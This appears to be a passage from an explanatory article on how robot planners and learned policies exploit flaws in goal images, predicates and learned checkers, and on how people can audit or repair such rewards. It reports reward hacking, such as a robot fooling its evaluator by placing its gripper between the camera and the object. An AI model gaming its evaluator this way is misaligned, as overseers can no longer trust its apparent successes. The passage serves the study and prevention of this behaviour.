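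But an agent can still exploit what the camera can't see. Krakovna describes a robot, trained to grasp using human feedback, that fooled its evaluator by holding its gripper between the camera and the object. The same trick could satisfy a goal image taken from that camera.

Matching the whole image also creates a loophole. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) includes ten failed attempts to open a tap in which the arm is in nearly the same position as in a successful attempt, but the tap is untouched. Such a failure can match the goal image very closely if the arm fills much more of the image than the tap does. The study's vision-language judge became substantially more accurate when it could compare each image with pictures of the start and of a success, but it also had a description of the task, and the test had only 20 images.

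The planner exploits an image encoder's errors just as it exploits a checker's. If one of 300 predicted scenes has an encoding close to the goal's by chance, the planner will choose it even if the cup is in the wrong place. Such errors are plausible because tiny changes to goal images can mislead an encoder. None of these studies tested the same robot with both a relation and a goal image, so it is unknown which format planners exploit more.

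### Reading the goal before the robot acts

A person can read on(cup, plate) and upright(cup) before the robot moves and notice that released(cup) is missing. A goal image shows the desired scene but not which differences from it the system will tolerate.

Finding such flaws requires reading the predicates' definitions as well as their names. Popov and colleagues' condition, that a brick be at least 3 cm above the table, looks reasonable, but the program measured the height from the brick's underside. To catch the flaw, someone would have had to read the definition and ask what besides lifting the brick could raise its underside by 3 cm. A simulator makes this easier, because a programmer can search for strange scenes that satisfy the definition before using it as a goal.

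Written rules can also guide a planner without a learned judge. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, describes rules that return a margin instead of yes or no. If a gripper must close within 25 cm of the table, closing at 10 cm gives a margin of +15 cm and closing at 30 cm gives −5 cm. A person can read such a rule, and a planner can use the margin to compare failed plans. But Wan and colleagues point out that the rule is reliable only if it describes the task properly and the robot measures the scene correctly.

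Nobody can read a learned checker this way, because its boundary between "on" and "not on" is spread over millions or billions of numbers. People can only test it on examples. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly accepts no more than one failure in 5,800, they would have to test it on about 17,500 failed scenes and find no false acceptances. Even then, they would know little about how it handles the unusual scenes that a planner might seek out.

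Testing the checker on failures the robot actually produces is more useful. Luo and colleagues propose running the untrained policy, having a person or simulator label the outcomes, and comparing the checker's average scores for those outcomes. In the drawer task, they expect wrong-drawer failures to increase with training if those failures score above the average of all attempts. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run took 5,040 attempts.

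In simulation, the researchers could also repair the reward. After each attempt, the program returned every object that wasn't named in the instruction to its original place, rendered the scene again and gave the new images to the same judge. Wrong-drawer failures, which had scored far above the average for all attempts, now averaged 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. In the arrangement where 69% of attempts had ended with the wrong cube on the block, none did after training with the repaired reward, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair requires a goal that names its objects, so it can be used with relational goals but not with goal images.
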